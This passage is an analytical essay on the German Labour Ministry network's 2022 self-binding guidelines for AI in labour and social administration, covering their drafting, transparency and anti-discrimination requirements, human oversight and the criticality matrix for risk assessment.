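# The German Labour Ministry's 2022 Guidelines for AI in Labour and Social Administration

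## Who wrote the guidelines and how, 2020 to 2022

The *Selbstverpflichtende Leitlinien für den KI-Einsatz in der behördlichen Praxis* ("self-binding guidelines for the use of AI in official practice") are principles, recommendations and checklists for German authorities that pay pensions and unemployment benefit, find work for jobseekers and insure employees against accidents. A group of about twenty of these authorities, the Netzwerk KI in der Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung ("AI network in labour and social administration"), wrote the guidelines in a project of the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS), then headed by Hubertus Heil. The text is dated October 2022, and the network published it in November. "Self-binding" means that the authorities adopted the guidelines for themselves. They are not a law and give citizens no new right to sue.

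The document opens with seven pairs of values, followed by four practical chapters on starting an AI project, assessing its risks, checking its data for quality and bias, and explaining the system to the people it affects. The drafters were thinking mainly of machine learning, software that derives its rules from data, but they want authorities to apply the guidelines to every algorithmic decision system, including those that do not learn. They wrote primarily for project managers, but also for senior officials, developers, the public and staff councils, the elected bodies that represent public employees. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which uses AI systems as scientific experiments, has some leeway for research. It checks in each case how far it can apply the guidelines, but it must still follow the values.

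Linda Wichman, the ministry official who runs the network, points out in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für eine leistungsfähige Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung* (2025) that almost everyone in Germany deals with one of these authorities sooner or later, often in a crisis such as an accident at work or the loss of a job. The authorities hold records of people's illnesses, jobs, families and finances. If software that helps process benefit claims makes a mistake, the consequences for the applicant can be serious, and someone on basic income support has little to fall back on while an office corrects the error.

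In 2022 AI still had few uses in the administration. The drafters mention two examples. The Federal Employment Agency (BA) had software that recognised students' enrolment certificates, and one accident insurer used AI to pick out promising recourse cases, in which it might recover its costs from someone else.

### The authorities and their workload

The BA runs unemployment insurance and job placement. It also runs most of the country's jobcentres jointly with municipalities, though some municipalities run theirs alone. Jobcentres are the local offices that pay basic income support to jobseekers and help them find work.

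*Den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung partizipativ gestalten* (Wichman and Winkler, 2022) gives figures for the scale of labour and social administration. In April 2022 about 715,000 people received unemployment benefit and almost 3.6 million received basic income support. The BA handled some 9,600 applications for unemployment benefit and 5,500 for child benefit every day. The pension insurers received nearly 1.7 million new pension applications in 2020 and slightly more for rehabilitation. In the same year employers and others reported 760,000 accidents at work to the accident insurers, plus 152,000 on the way to or from work. The BA had 95,000 employees and the pension insurance about 61,000.

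Wichman and Winkler present these numbers as a measure of what AI could do for citizens and staff, but the same numbers measure equally well how many people a badly built system could affect.

The matter was urgent because the network expected about ten million pension applications as the baby boomers retired, while retirements from the same generation would leave fewer staff to process them.

The printed list of members has 19 entries:

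| Field | Members | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Accident insurance | Nine insurers for branches of industry and services, the insurer for the federal civil service and railway, and the umbrella association DGUV | 11 |
| Pensions | Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund; the pension insurance for mining, rail and sea | 2 |
| Unemployment insurance and job placement | Federal Employment Agency (BA) | 1 |
| Farming, forestry and horticulture | Their social insurance fund (SVLFG) | 1 |
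| Artists | Artists' Social Insurance Fund | 1 |
| Supervision of social insurers | Federal Office for Social Security | 1 |
| Research on safety at work | Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 1 |
| Ministry | BMAS | 1 |

More than half the entries come from accident insurance. The BA, which makes the largest share of decisions about people without work, has one. But the BA employs 95,000 people, and its single delegation may have had more influence on the discussions than several from small insurers.

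### From the AI Observatory to a finished text

The network grew out of an earlier project, the AI Observatory (KI-Observatorium). The federal government's AI strategy of November 2018 had called for a unit to study how AI changes work and society. This unit became a project of the ministry's Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, a department for digital work and society started in October 2018 to combine ordinary ministerial work with that of a think tank. The Bundesregierung (2020), answering questions from the liberal FDP group in parliament, said the Observatory had been fully operational since 2 March 2020, with a team of eight and a budget of 20 million euros up to 2022.

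Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, welcomed the new unit at its public opening the next day and asked for a more factual debate about AI. According to the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, the Observatory's early work included indicators for the spread and effects of AI, possible forms of certification, and the interaction of people and machines.

Wichman and Winkler explain why the ministry then turned to its own authorities. Many offices had neither the expertise nor the time to work out what AI could do for them. The benefits they administer differ so much that one office cannot simply take over another's system. Parts of the public service also tolerate no errors. Wichman and Winkler call this attitude indispensable for many procedures but a poor fit for trying out new technology, where a project must be allowed to fail. Their answer was to let the authorities learn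 from each other.

In spring 2021 the Denkfabrik invited all 22 authorities in the ministry's area of responsibility to join the network, which began work that May. The European Commission had just proposed what later became the EU AI Act, and the network wanted to give offices guidance they could use before that law was in place.

The main format was the "KI-Lab", an online workshop with talks, examples from practice and discussion. The authorities sent people from their IT departments and other units who had dealt with AI or had already led an AI project, and the ministry's specialist departments also took part. The organisers chose outside speakers from research and public administration to suit the interests of the participating authorities. Members often held working meetings between the labs, and they could continue their discussions and write the text together on a shared online platform.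 Wichman puts the size of the group at about 40 experts.

The drafters began with the values, drawing on existing work on AI ethics, and then chose the subjects of the four practical chapters themselves. The first version does not deal in detail with the skills staff need, the staffing of the authorities, data protection, or how the guidelines relate to cost-benefit calculations. The drafters listed these gaps and promised to address them later, and to review the guidelines once the European law was in place.

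The Denkfabrik paid for the project and coordinated it with the support of the think tank iRights.Lab. It is hard to tell how much of the wording came from iRights.Lab. The printed guidelines list the network as the author, while iRights.Lab writes on its project page, *Network AI in Labour and Social Administration*, "Together, we have written guidelines". Both statements can be true, but the second suggests that the firm did more than administrative work.

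As far as the record shows, Heil played a small part. *Einführungsprozesse von KI-Anwendungen menschenzentriert gestalten*, a set of slides from November 2022 that lists Wichman as the contact, credits the Denkfabrik with starting the network and Heil with opening it in May 2021. In its newsletter in spring 2021, the department announced that Heil would open the "AI Future Centres" in connection with a conference on AI and work on 19 and 20 May, but did not mention the network. It is unclear whether he opened both on the same occasion.

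Heil's public statements in this period were about working life in general. At a summit on platform work in April 2021, he asked whether "gig, crowd, and cloud" was as easy-going for the workers as it sounded. He also wrote a foreword to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a study of the new world of work, which has a second foreword by managers and unionists from IBM and the union ver.di. There is no known statement by him from the drafting period on AI in public authorities, and the guidelines have no ministerial foreword. Officials and consultants wrote the guidelines, so it would be a mistake to quote them as Heil's words.

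### What the drafters built on

For the seven pairs of values the network names six sources, all of them official:

- the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by an expert group that the European Commission had set up
- the report of the Data Ethics Commission, a German advisory body
- the final report of the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI
- the federal government's AI strategy
- the Hambach Declaration on AI by the conference of German data protection authorities
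- the OECD's recommendations on AI

The introduction also credits civil society with "concrete contributions" to the debate and gives three examples. The first is the Algo.Rules, in which the private foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab set out rules for designing algorithmic systems. The second is a tool for assessing the impact of automated decisions, which the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch had developed for the canton of Zurich. The third is a concept paper on AI in the world of work by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB).

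In the chapter on starting a project, the drafters acknowledge a 2020 handbook for public administration from the Algo.Rules project as one starting point for their recommendations and questions. iRights.Lab, the think tank that supported the drafters, had helped to write the Algo.Rules, so they were drawing on its earlier work. The text therefore did not come from the offices alone, though there is nothing improper in that, since a ministry hires such a firm for its experience.

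### Who took part, and who did not

The ministry's officials describe the process as participatory and "bottom-up". Wichman and Winkler adapt co-creation, a method based on working with people instead of only for them. In their version, the stakeholders are the authorities themselves, and the method serves to loosen hierarchies within and between them.

By that measure, the claim is fairly well supported. People with practical experience of AI projects discussed their own difficulties, set the agenda and worked on the text. However, the evidence comes from the organisers. Wichman led the network, and Mareike Winkler, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oldenburg, was a research fellow of the Denkfabrik, though both wrote in a personal capacity.

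There is little evidence that the people affected by the decisions had a say. Every member is a public body, a social insurer or the insurers' association, and none is a claimants' group, trade union or welfare association. Wichman and Winkler describe the KI-Labs in some detail, but the only outside speakers they mention came from research and administration.

The OECD's *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, by contrast reports input from "stakeholders from civil society" but does not name any. Germany's national contact point added the entry in October 2025, almost three years after the guidelines' publication, so it is a later government summary more than independent evidence. The phrase may refer to iRights.Lab, or to speakers whom the earlier accounts do not mention. Judging by the available documents, civil society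 influenced the guidelines through work it had already published, and people who depend on benefits did not take part as a group.

The drafters knew the argument for broad participation. For individual AI projects, they recommend making participation as open as possible because it reveals errors earlier, and they suggest expense allowances for marginalised or civil society groups that cannot afford to attend. An exercise in the 2022 slides asked participants whose views an office should seek before it uses AI to simplify application forms. The suggested answers include the citizens who fill in the forms, people with poor German, people with disabilities and the welfare associations. These recommendations cover AI projects and not the writing of guidelines, so the network broke no rule of its own, but the same reasoning could easily apply to both.

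The ministry mostly talked to its own authorities about their use of AI, but the same department also had contacts outside the administration, including unions, on AI at work in general. In 2020 the federal government said that the Observatory would hold exchanges with the social partners (unions and employers) and that it was seeking to involve civil society too. According to the OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025), it works with businesses, unions, civil society and researchers. It also ran an expert dialogue called "Human-technology interaction: working with AI". A 2021 article from that dialogue in DGUV Forum, the accident insurers' magazine, called on all groups in society to help shape how people behave with the new tools.

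### Which offices the guidelines cover

Sources differ on the number of authorities involved. Wichman and Winkler counted 19 in mid-2022, three fewer than the Denkfabrik had invited, but did not name those that stayed away. The printed list also has 19 entries, including the ministry itself, but the number is given as 20 in the introduction a few pages later and in the slides. According to a note on the list, the farmers' fund also acts for two supplementary pension funds, but counting those would make 21. The discrepancy is probably a clerical error.

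The German list names only two pension insurers, the federal one and the one for mining, rail and sea, and leaves out the regional insurers. The official English version, *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work*, calls the federal insurer "German Statutory Pension Insurance", which could lead foreign readers to think the whole system had signed up.

The jobcentres matter more. Those that the BA runs jointly with a municipality depend at least partly on the BA's technology. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Digitalstrategie des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* (2024) explains that all of them take online applications for income support through the portal Jobcenter.Digital, where people can log in with a BA account. The BA's commitment should therefore cover the software it provides to them.

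Jobcentres that a municipality runs alone are most likely not bound by the guidelines, although they pay the same benefit under the same federal law as other jobcentres. The guidelines are a self-commitment, which binds only those who make it, and the Denkfabrik invited 22 authorities at federal level but no municipalities. These jobcentres are still free to follow the guidelines.

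## What the 2022 text asks for on transparency and non-discrimination

The Netzwerk KI in der Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung used *muss* ("must") or *ist zu* ("is to") for what authorities adopting the guidelines are obliged to do, and *sollte* ("should") for what it recommended. Many of the obligations repeat the constitution or data protection law, which bind the authorities anyway. The guidelines only recommend telling citizens when AI helped prepare a decision about them, although this is probably the promise that matters most to citizens.

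| Pair of values | What it means for an authority | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness and the common good | AI serves citizens and staff, for example through shorter waits, and is accessible to people with disabilities | Must |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | AI has no discriminatory effects, and hearings and other legal safeguards still take place | Must |
| Explainability and transparency | Citizens can find out that AI played a part in a decision, and how | Mostly should |
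| Privacy and protection of personality | Personal data serve only their original purpose, as a rule, and the authority rejects systems that could be used to monitor its own staff | Must |
| Security and robustness | Systems withstand attacks and give reliable results, with precautions against failure | Must, where necessary |
| Ability to intervene and responsibility | The authority can change the system or switch it off, a human has the final say, and citizens keep their rights to object and sue | Must |
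| Ecological sustainability and sparing use of resources | The authority chooses energy-efficient systems where technically possible | Should |

The rule on monitoring staff covers every AI system that *could* be used for this purpose, whatever the authority bought it for. Software that records which clerk accepted which suggestion, for example, could also be used to compare clerks. Yet an office needs such records to find out whether its staff still check the suggestions, and the Guidelines also ask how offices document decisions that people and AI make together. They do not explain how to reconcile this need for records with the monitoring rule. One way might be to evaluate the records without names.

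Each of the four practical chapters has a short introduction and a checklist of three or four steps, most of which consist of questions for the project team. The questions in the chapter on starting a project cover what problem the office wants to solve, who should take part and how to organise the work. If people wait too long for a benefit, for instance, the goal should be that they get it sooner, not that clerks work faster. The guidelines also warn against automating a bad process. The chapter's list of roles comes from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*, the Algo.Rules handbook, and was extended from eleven to fourteen. The chapter on risk places systems on a chart called the criticality matrix.

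### Telling citizens about AI and explaining it

The guidelines begin with a general requirement that how a system works and how it reaches a result be clear enough for each group to fulfil its role. For example, clerks must be able to spot errors, and citizens must be able to question the outcome.

Under the guidelines, citizens should be told whenever AI helped prepare a decision. How they are told depends on the system. A chatbot or form-filling assistant, which people use directly, can carry a label. If AI helped process an application, the authority can add a note to the *Bescheid*, the official notice that grants or refuses a benefit. A website can cover systems that have nothing to do with applications, such as one that predicts server overloads, and can offer more detail on the others. These are only examples in the guidelines, so an authority that mentioned its benefit software only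 on a website would not clearly break them, though few applicants are likely to look there.

Knowing that software played a part in a decision is of little use without an explanation. A general explanation covers the whole model, including its criteria and limits, but usually doesn't show why a particular applicant's claim failed. The authority must therefore also explain the individual result, without revealing other applicants' data. According to the Guidelines, this second explanation is often sufficient for citizens. Developers and clerks need fuller explanations and also training, which explanations cannot replace.

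Anyone can follow a decision tree with a few branches once the authority discloses the rules and the data, but a neural network remains opaque even then. Authorities must prefer a simple model where it suits the task as well as a complex one. This condition leaves them a lot of discretion, because the Guidelines do not specify how much accuracy an authority should give up for clarity.

If an authority uses an opaque model, it must, where possible, explain the results with prototypes (typical cases for comparison) or counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change in the input that would have led to a different result. In an invented example, software recommends refusing a rent supplement to a woman whose recorded income is 1,450 euros a month. The counterfactual explanation is that the software would have recommended granting the supplement if her income were 1,400 euros and everything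 else were unchanged. If the office had mistaken a one-off payment of 80 euros for monthly income, she could see that the error affected the recommendation, and object. She still would not know whether the 1,400-euro limit is lawful.

The checklist has four steps, and the project team must answer the questions under each:

1. Identify the target groups and what each needs to know. Besides developers, clerks and citizens, the drafters list staff councils, equality officers, supervisory bodies, courts, unions and NGOs.
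2. Explain how the system works in general, including its purpose, the weight of its criteria, its limits and its past error rates.
3. Explain the individual decision, in words and graphics that people can understand and easily get hold of.
4. Choose the method of explanation and the level of detail, depending on the risk and the audience.

The authority must test the explanations with the target groups before launch and keep testing them afterwards. The error rates in step 2 include both false alarms and missed cases. The guidelines don't ask for these rates separately for women and men, or for Germans and foreigners, which would also have made the step a test for discrimination.

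### The gap in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gave people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The Guidelines take this to mean that an authority must show the main factors behind an individual decision. But they read the duty as covering only fully automated decisions, so the GDPR would require no such explanation when AI makes a recommendation and a clerk decides. The Guidelines treat this as a significant gap, because automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, means the recommendation may affect the citizen almost as strongly as an automated decision would. They therefore say authorities should ensure transparency and explanations in these cases too.

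This was a fair reading in 2022. The GDPR ties the duty to decisions "based solely on automated processing" and requires the information "at least in those cases", so authorities may explain more but do not have to. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then interpreted "decision" broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerns a woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its business partners made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a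 law with suitable safeguards permits it or the person consents.

It is uncertain how far this ruling applies to a benefits office. The CJEU was worried about a loophole between organisations, where the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank could not, because it generally did not know the details. That argument does not fit an authority that runs its own software and also decides on the claim. However, the court also relied on the "determining role" of the score, and a software suggestion that clerks almost always follow plays much the same role. In such an office, the explanation that the guidelines only recommend may well now be a legal duty. Where clerks really examine each case, the reading in the guidelines still seems right.

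The CJEU later took a position close to the drafters' own advice on what an explanation should contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian dispute in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The company that ran the check must explain, in a way the customer can understand, which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

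An authority that buys its software may not know enough to explain it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job placement service of Barcelona's city council, whose staff search for candidates on a private company's platform. Neither the service nor the auditors had access to the platform's rules for matching and ranking people. The German guidelines' chapter on transparency does not advise authorities on what to demand from a supplier.

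### What counts as bias

The guidelines are strictest on discrimination. Authorities must avoid discriminatory effects under all circumstances, especially those related to traits that the constitution protects, such as sex, origin, language, faith and disability. This applies even when the discrimination is unintended. A discriminatory system can distort every decision that relies on it, but a single correction can also improve them all.

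The guidelines take their definition of bias from the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI, which defines it as faulty behaviour caused by a systematic distortion, usually in the training data. A data set is biased, for instance, if it contains far more men than women although the population is balanced. An office has to know the make-up of the population to notice this.

The guidelines also speak of bias when a system reproduces existing discrimination, which can happen even if its data are accurate. If employers have long turned women down for certain jobs, software trained on flawless records of their hiring will learn to predict further rejections. To prevent this, someone has to decide that the system should not simply continue past hiring patterns.

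The chapter gives an example from accident insurance. An insurer compared the number of recognised occupational diseases per employee in the chemical and leather industries. The rate was clearly higher in the chemical industry. However, the chemical industry also had much denser medical care, including regular examinations by company doctors, which the leather industry did not have. Its doctors therefore found diseases that would have gone unnoticed in the leather industry.

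Suppose, for example, that in each industry 100 out of 10,000 workers fall ill because of their work, and that doctors recognise 80 of these cases in the chemical industry but only 30 in the leather industry. The records would then show a risk of 0.8 per cent for chemical workers and 0.3 per cent for leather workers, although the true risk for both is 1 per cent. A program that planned inspections from these records would send inspectors to the chemical plants and neglect the leather workers, whose illnesses are already less likely to be recognised.

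Routine data checks would probably miss this error, because no field is empty and every recorded case is real. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. To find the error, someone has to know how the two industries organise their medical care.

### Checks, artificial data and diverse teams

Under the data checklist, the project team first works out which data it needs, compares them with what it has, cleans them and then looks for bias. The guidelines list twelve marks of good data, such as being complete and up to date, and ten common causes of poor data. One cause is that values end up in the wrong field when someone translates a foreign document. The guidelines treat this as a technical fault, but it would mainly affect people with foreign papers.

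If the data contain too few women or non-white people, for example, an office can add artificial records that resemble real ones. It must then make sure the whole data set is still representative. Artificial records can balance the groups but cannot supply missing facts. In the leather industry, they would multiply the recognised cases, while the unrecognised ones would still be missing.

The guidelines say that teams should be diverse in social origin, family history of migration and gender identity, and should include social scientists or work psychologists where the project needs them. They cite literature to support the expectation that such teams will notice sources of discrimination earlier, but give no example from the authorities.

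The guidelines also describe continuing evaluation as the only way to catch risks that appear after launch, and call for feedback at every stage of a project. The audit in Barcelona supports this. Galdón-Clavell found that the gap between women and men in reaching the shortlist shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single test in either year would have been misleading. If a German authority discovers bias after it has issued decisions, it must check in each case whether the decision is unlawful and whether it has to withdraw it.

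The guidelines describe software for detecting bias automatically as still at the trial stage and mention a free toolkit from IBM. Researchers had already used that toolkit on German unemployment records a year earlier.

### Leaving out sex and nationality

The guidelines advise authorities to leave out traits that are irrelevant to the task. If sex does not matter, for example, it should not be in the training data. Authorities must also make sure that other traits do not act as proxies for it, which is much harder. The guidelines cite an Amazon recruitment tool that strongly favoured men even though its training data did not state applicants' sex, because other details in their CVs revealed it. The guidelines acknowledge that deleting those traits afterwards may not work either.

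Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) had tested the same problem in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, using data much closer to the authorities' own work. They studied how well software could predict which newly unemployed people would be out of work for more than a year, and whom an employment service would support if it relied on those predictions. The BA did not use these models and at the time left such judgements largely to its caseworkers, so the results do not describe any system in operation.

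The researchers used a 2 per cent sample of administrative labour records from the BA's research institute. The sample covered 303,724 people and 643,690 spells of unemployment between 2010 and 2016, about 15 per cent of which lasted more than a year. The models used 157 details, such as age, education and last wage, but not sex or German nationality. The researchers trained the models on spells that began between 2010 and 2015 and checked the forecasts against 89,710 spells from 2016.

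The best model, which combined many small decision trees, scored 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. A refined form of ordinary regression, which can be easier to interpret, scored 0.760. Among the tenth of spells that each model rated most at risk, 37.4 per cent were in fact long for the complex model and 35.1 per cent for the regression. The difference is about 200 correct predictions in the sample, or roughly 10,000 a year nationwide if the sample is typical. Under the guidelines, an official could argue from the close scores that the two models are "equally" suitable, or from the extra correct predictions that they are not.

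Kern and colleagues then compared three rules for choosing whom to support. The rule that selects the middle half imitates Austria's employment service, which reportedly concentrated its support on people with middling prospects. The table shows the differences for the best model in percentage points. A plus means the rule selects women more often than men, or non-Germans more often than Germans.

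| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 |
| Selecting the 10% at highest risk | +3 | −6 |
| Selecting the 25% at highest risk | +7 | −12 |
| Selecting the middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

The model was not given anyone's sex or nationality, yet it turned small differences between groups into much larger ones. Non-Germans would have received less support than Germans under a rule that targeted people at the highest risk, but far more under one that targeted people at medium risk. The nationality gaps were mostly smaller among people with a high-school diploma, but did not disappear. Training the models only on data from 2015, which might have contained fewer traces of old discrimination, made little difference.

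It is unclear which of these results would be fair. German law requires the employment service to improve women's chances on the labour market, so one might accept a model that selects more women for support, as the researchers point out.

They could measure the gaps only because they had the sex and nationality of the people in the sample. The guidelines do not forbid an authority to keep such data for tests, since the advice concerns training data. But the drafters never recommend keeping it, and their emphasis on using no more personal data than necessary could easily lead an office to delete it. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of the records did not state gender. In the remaining data, Galdón-Clavell found no significant overall difference between women and men, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate.

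The guidelines contain no measure of fairness and set no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. The drafters call fairness a matter of negotiation and want the affected groups to take part. They had no European threshold to adopt because, as Galdón-Clavell notes, EU law sets none. Auditors often use an American benchmark, under which a group is at a disadvantage if its success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The German model would have failed this test when it selected a quarter of all spells, because the 12-point gap meant that the rate for non-Germans was at most about 70 per cent of the rate for Germans.

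An authority that follows the guidelines might never calculate such a figure. The guidelines' examples of how to measure a project's effects are the satisfaction of staff and citizens, shorter processing times and the number of applications processed per day.

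## Human oversight and risk assessment in the 2022 text

The guidelines set no limit on errors or unequal results, so a lot depends on the people who work with the software. A human must always make the final decision, and the authority must be able to change a system or switch it off at any time. The Netzwerk KI in der Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung recognised that this requires a unit in the authority with both the knowledge and the power to intervene when something goes wrong. The authority therefore has to settle roles and powers while the system is still in development, and it may need emergency plans and a backup for when the system is off.

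Under the guidelines, it must be clear at all times who is responsible. That person should also feel responsible and act accordingly, which an authority can't achieve just by naming them in a document.

Citizens can still sue or lodge an objection (*Widerspruch*), which makes the authority review its decision. But bad advice from a chatbot is not a formal decision that they can object to, so the guidelines suggest an additional, informal way to complain about such systems.

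### Automation bias

Leaving the final decision to a human protects citizens only if that person really makes it. Automation bias can prevent this, because clerks who trust the software may take contradictory information less seriously. For example, a clerk who has already seen the software recommend refusing a course of rehabilitation may only skim a doctor's letter in favour of the rehabilitation. The guidelines cite no measurements of how often this happens in public offices.

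Clerks need information, time and competence to check an AI system's suggestion properly. They might be told how likely the result is to be wrong and be able to open the data and documents behind it. Competence comes from training, which should cover the fact that AI systems make mistakes.

Clerks also need the freedom to depart from the suggestion, so the guidelines include the question of how an office treats those who do. Many clerks will probably accept the suggestion if that takes one click and a thorough check means explaining themselves to a superior. One technical remedy in the guidelines is software that supplies several indicators which the clerk must actively use. This makes it harder to approve a result without thought, though a clerk in a hurry could still just count how many indicators support each decision.

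Time for checking is probably the hardest condition to maintain, especially if an office measures success by applications processed per day. The guidelines set no minimum amount of time. If software halves the work on a case and managers then double the quota, staff gain no time for checking.

### Ranking and pre-sorting

Some software only selects the cases that a clerk will see, or puts them in order, without recommending a decision. An office then has to examine human control separately for the cases selected and for those left out.

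An accident insurer used AI to find promising recourse cases. Its staff could study every case the software selected and still never notice a good one it had missed, which would cost the insurer money. If an employment office used a ranking to decide whom to offer a training course, a jobseeker near the bottom would lose an opportunity and would usually receive no notice to object to.

According to the guidelines, control is greatest when staff fully examine every case by hand, whatever the software has done beforehand. It is minimal when they routinely approve the results because they lack the time, information or competence to check them. In between, staff might fully examine the selected cases and check a sample of the rest.

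The guidelines don't say how large the sample should be. If the software has wrongly passed over 2 per cent of the remaining cases, there is a 36 per cent chance that a random sample of 50 will contain none of these errors. An office could easily take finding no errors as proof that the selection works.

### How the criticality matrix works

Authorities must assess the risks of an AI system. They should do so first at the planning stage, and again if there are complaints or errors or if the system or its use changes. They must also review critical systems regularly, even if none of these occur. The criticality matrix is one method they can use, but the guidelines do not require it.

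Krafft and Zweig proposed the original chart in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), an expert report for the federation of German consumer organisations. One axis shows how much harm a wrong judgement could do, and the other shows how easily people can get a second assessment. Someone who dislikes an online shop's recommendations can go to another shop, so such a system carries little risk. A monopoly is more dangerous, but a right to object can partly make up for the lack of competitors. Krafft and Zweig give the example of income tax returns, which some German states already check automatically. Taxpayers cannot choose another tax office, but if they object, a human official will reassess the case.

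The network kept the harm axis and broadened the other axis into "dependence". This makes sense for social administration, because a pensioner who distrusts the pension insurer's software cannot take the claim to another insurer.

The project team judges potential harm by imagining a plausible worst case, regardless of its likelihood. It estimates how many people an error would affect, which of their rights or claims are at stake and how badly they would suffer. It considers personal circumstances as well as the sum of money, and includes benefits in kind such as rehabilitation or training. The team also considers harm to society, such as a loss of trust in official information.

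It then judges dependence by three questions:

1. **Can people avoid the system?** Dependence is lower if staff can do the work without the software or replace it with another system, and if citizens have an easy route that involves no AI.
2. **Do humans check its results?** The less they check, the more critical the system. On this question alone, a fully automated decision gets the worst possible rating.
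3. **Can people get errors corrected?** They need to know about their remedies and be able to use them without too much effort. After an objection, a human should examine the individual case in substance and without the AI, because running the same process again would probably repeat the error.

The third question also covers what happens to people while they wait for an error to be corrected. Under Social Code Book X, the law on administrative procedure for social benefits, an authority must withdraw an unlawful refusal even after the deadline for objecting has passed. According to *SGB X*, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's edition of the law, the authority then generally pays the benefit for up to four years back, unless the refusal rests on information that the person deliberately falsified. But a payment that arrives two years late does not help someone pay rent in the meantime, so a system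 can remain critical even if every error can eventually be corrected.

Finally, the team marks the system's position on the chart, again assuming the worst case on each axis. The most critical systems combine high potential harm with high dependence.

### From a warning to an automatic rejection

The guidelines illustrate dependence with a fictional system that checks whether digital benefit applications are complete. Its basic task stays the same, but the office gives it more and more influence.

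| How the office uses the system | What happens to dependence |
|---|---|
| It warns applicants while they fill in the form. They can correct the mistake and submit the application. | Low |
| Applicants cannot submit the form until the system approves it. | Slightly higher, because they can no longer avoid the system |
| It warns a clerk, who must check the warning before the office asks for missing documents. | Higher, because the system now plays a small part in the decision |
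| It sorts out incomplete applications and an automatic letter requests the documents. Hardly anyone checks first. | Higher than with a proper check |
| The office rejects applications, and clerks lack the time or skill for a thorough check or face obstacles if they attempt one. | Also higher than with a proper check |
| It decides alone and sends the rejection. The applicant cannot easily apply again. | Considerably higher |

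The guidelines do not rank the fourth and fifth cases against each other. Both involve a human somewhere in the process, so an office cannot establish whether a human is in control just by pointing to a clerk's name in the file.

The guidelines use this example only to illustrate dependence, but the possible harm grows too. A false warning takes up a few minutes of an applicant's time, whereas a false rejection may cost them a month's income. The two axes are therefore less independent than the chart suggests, and a team that changes how an office uses a system should reassess both.

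### How much harm is a lot?

The second example, on benefit payments, covers only harm to individuals. A system is more critical if 1,000 euros are at stake instead of 100, or if an error affects 500 people instead of 50. It is also more critical if the people affected are poor, especially if they or their relatives live on the benefit.

Each of these comparisons is easy because only one thing changes. It is much harder to compare a system that could deprive 50 people of 1,000 euros each with one that could deprive 500 people of 100 euros each. The total is 50,000 euros in both cases. One could argue that the first is worse because losing 1,000 euros may mean losing a home, or that the second is worse because more people are harmed. The guidelines offer no rule for this, and they acknowledge that it is difficult in practice to estimate reliably whom an error would affect and how badly.

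Ignoring probability causes a further problem because the number of people affected by errors depends on the error rate, though the choice is reasonable at the planning stage, when nobody knows how often the system will fail. If a system handles 50,000 payments, an error rate of 1 per cent affects 500 people, and a rate of 0.1 per cent affects 50. The guidelines' two figures could thus describe the same system before and after an improvement. A team could avoid this by counting everyone whose payment goes through the system, but then nearly every large benefit system would be at the high end of the harm axis.

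### What follows from a position on the chart

The axes run from low to high without numbers, and no line separates critical from uncritical systems. Two offices could therefore place the same software differently, and only one would then schedule reviews. This weakens even the chapter's one clear consequence, the regular review of critical systems.

Krafft and Zweig also relied on judgement and warned that people with different points of view might not place a system in the same position. They therefore proposed a workshop where all the important parties discuss the position until they largely agree. The guidelines' risk chapter does not specify who should place a system on the chart. If the project team does so alone, it judges its own work and has a reason to be optimistic about how carefully clerks will check the results.

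The original proposal also attached duties to the chart. It divides systems into five classes, and each class up to the third includes the duties of those below it:

- **Class 0:** no permanent duties, but an investigation if someone suspects harm.
- **Class 1:** the operator names its quality measures and learning method, explains the system's role in the decision and lets outsiders test it with their own inputs.
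- **Class 2:** the operator also discloses what data it uses and lets inspectors recalculate its quality figures.
- **Class 3:** experts can examine the training data themselves and retrace how the system learned.
- **Class 4:** no learning system at all, unless its overall benefit is provably high enough.

As a rule of thumb, Krafft and Zweig put every system in at least class 1 if it forms part of a decision process subject to legal requirements. That would include any system used to decide on social benefits, so outsiders could test all such systems. The guidelines adopt neither the classes nor the duty to allow this testing.

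The network wrote that no complete account yet existed of how a system, its context and the necessary safeguards fit together, and it referred readers to the chapters on data and transparency. It may have left out fixed duties because the coming European law would set its own for high-risk systems. In the meantime, an office that found its system highly critical knew it should be more careful, but not exactly what it had to do.

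### Fully automated decisions and the law

The values chapter requires a human to make the final decision in every case. However, a footnote in the risk chapter says that a fully automated system may be non-critical overall if the decision hardly matters, an error can do practically no harm, and both citizens and staff can easily correct it.

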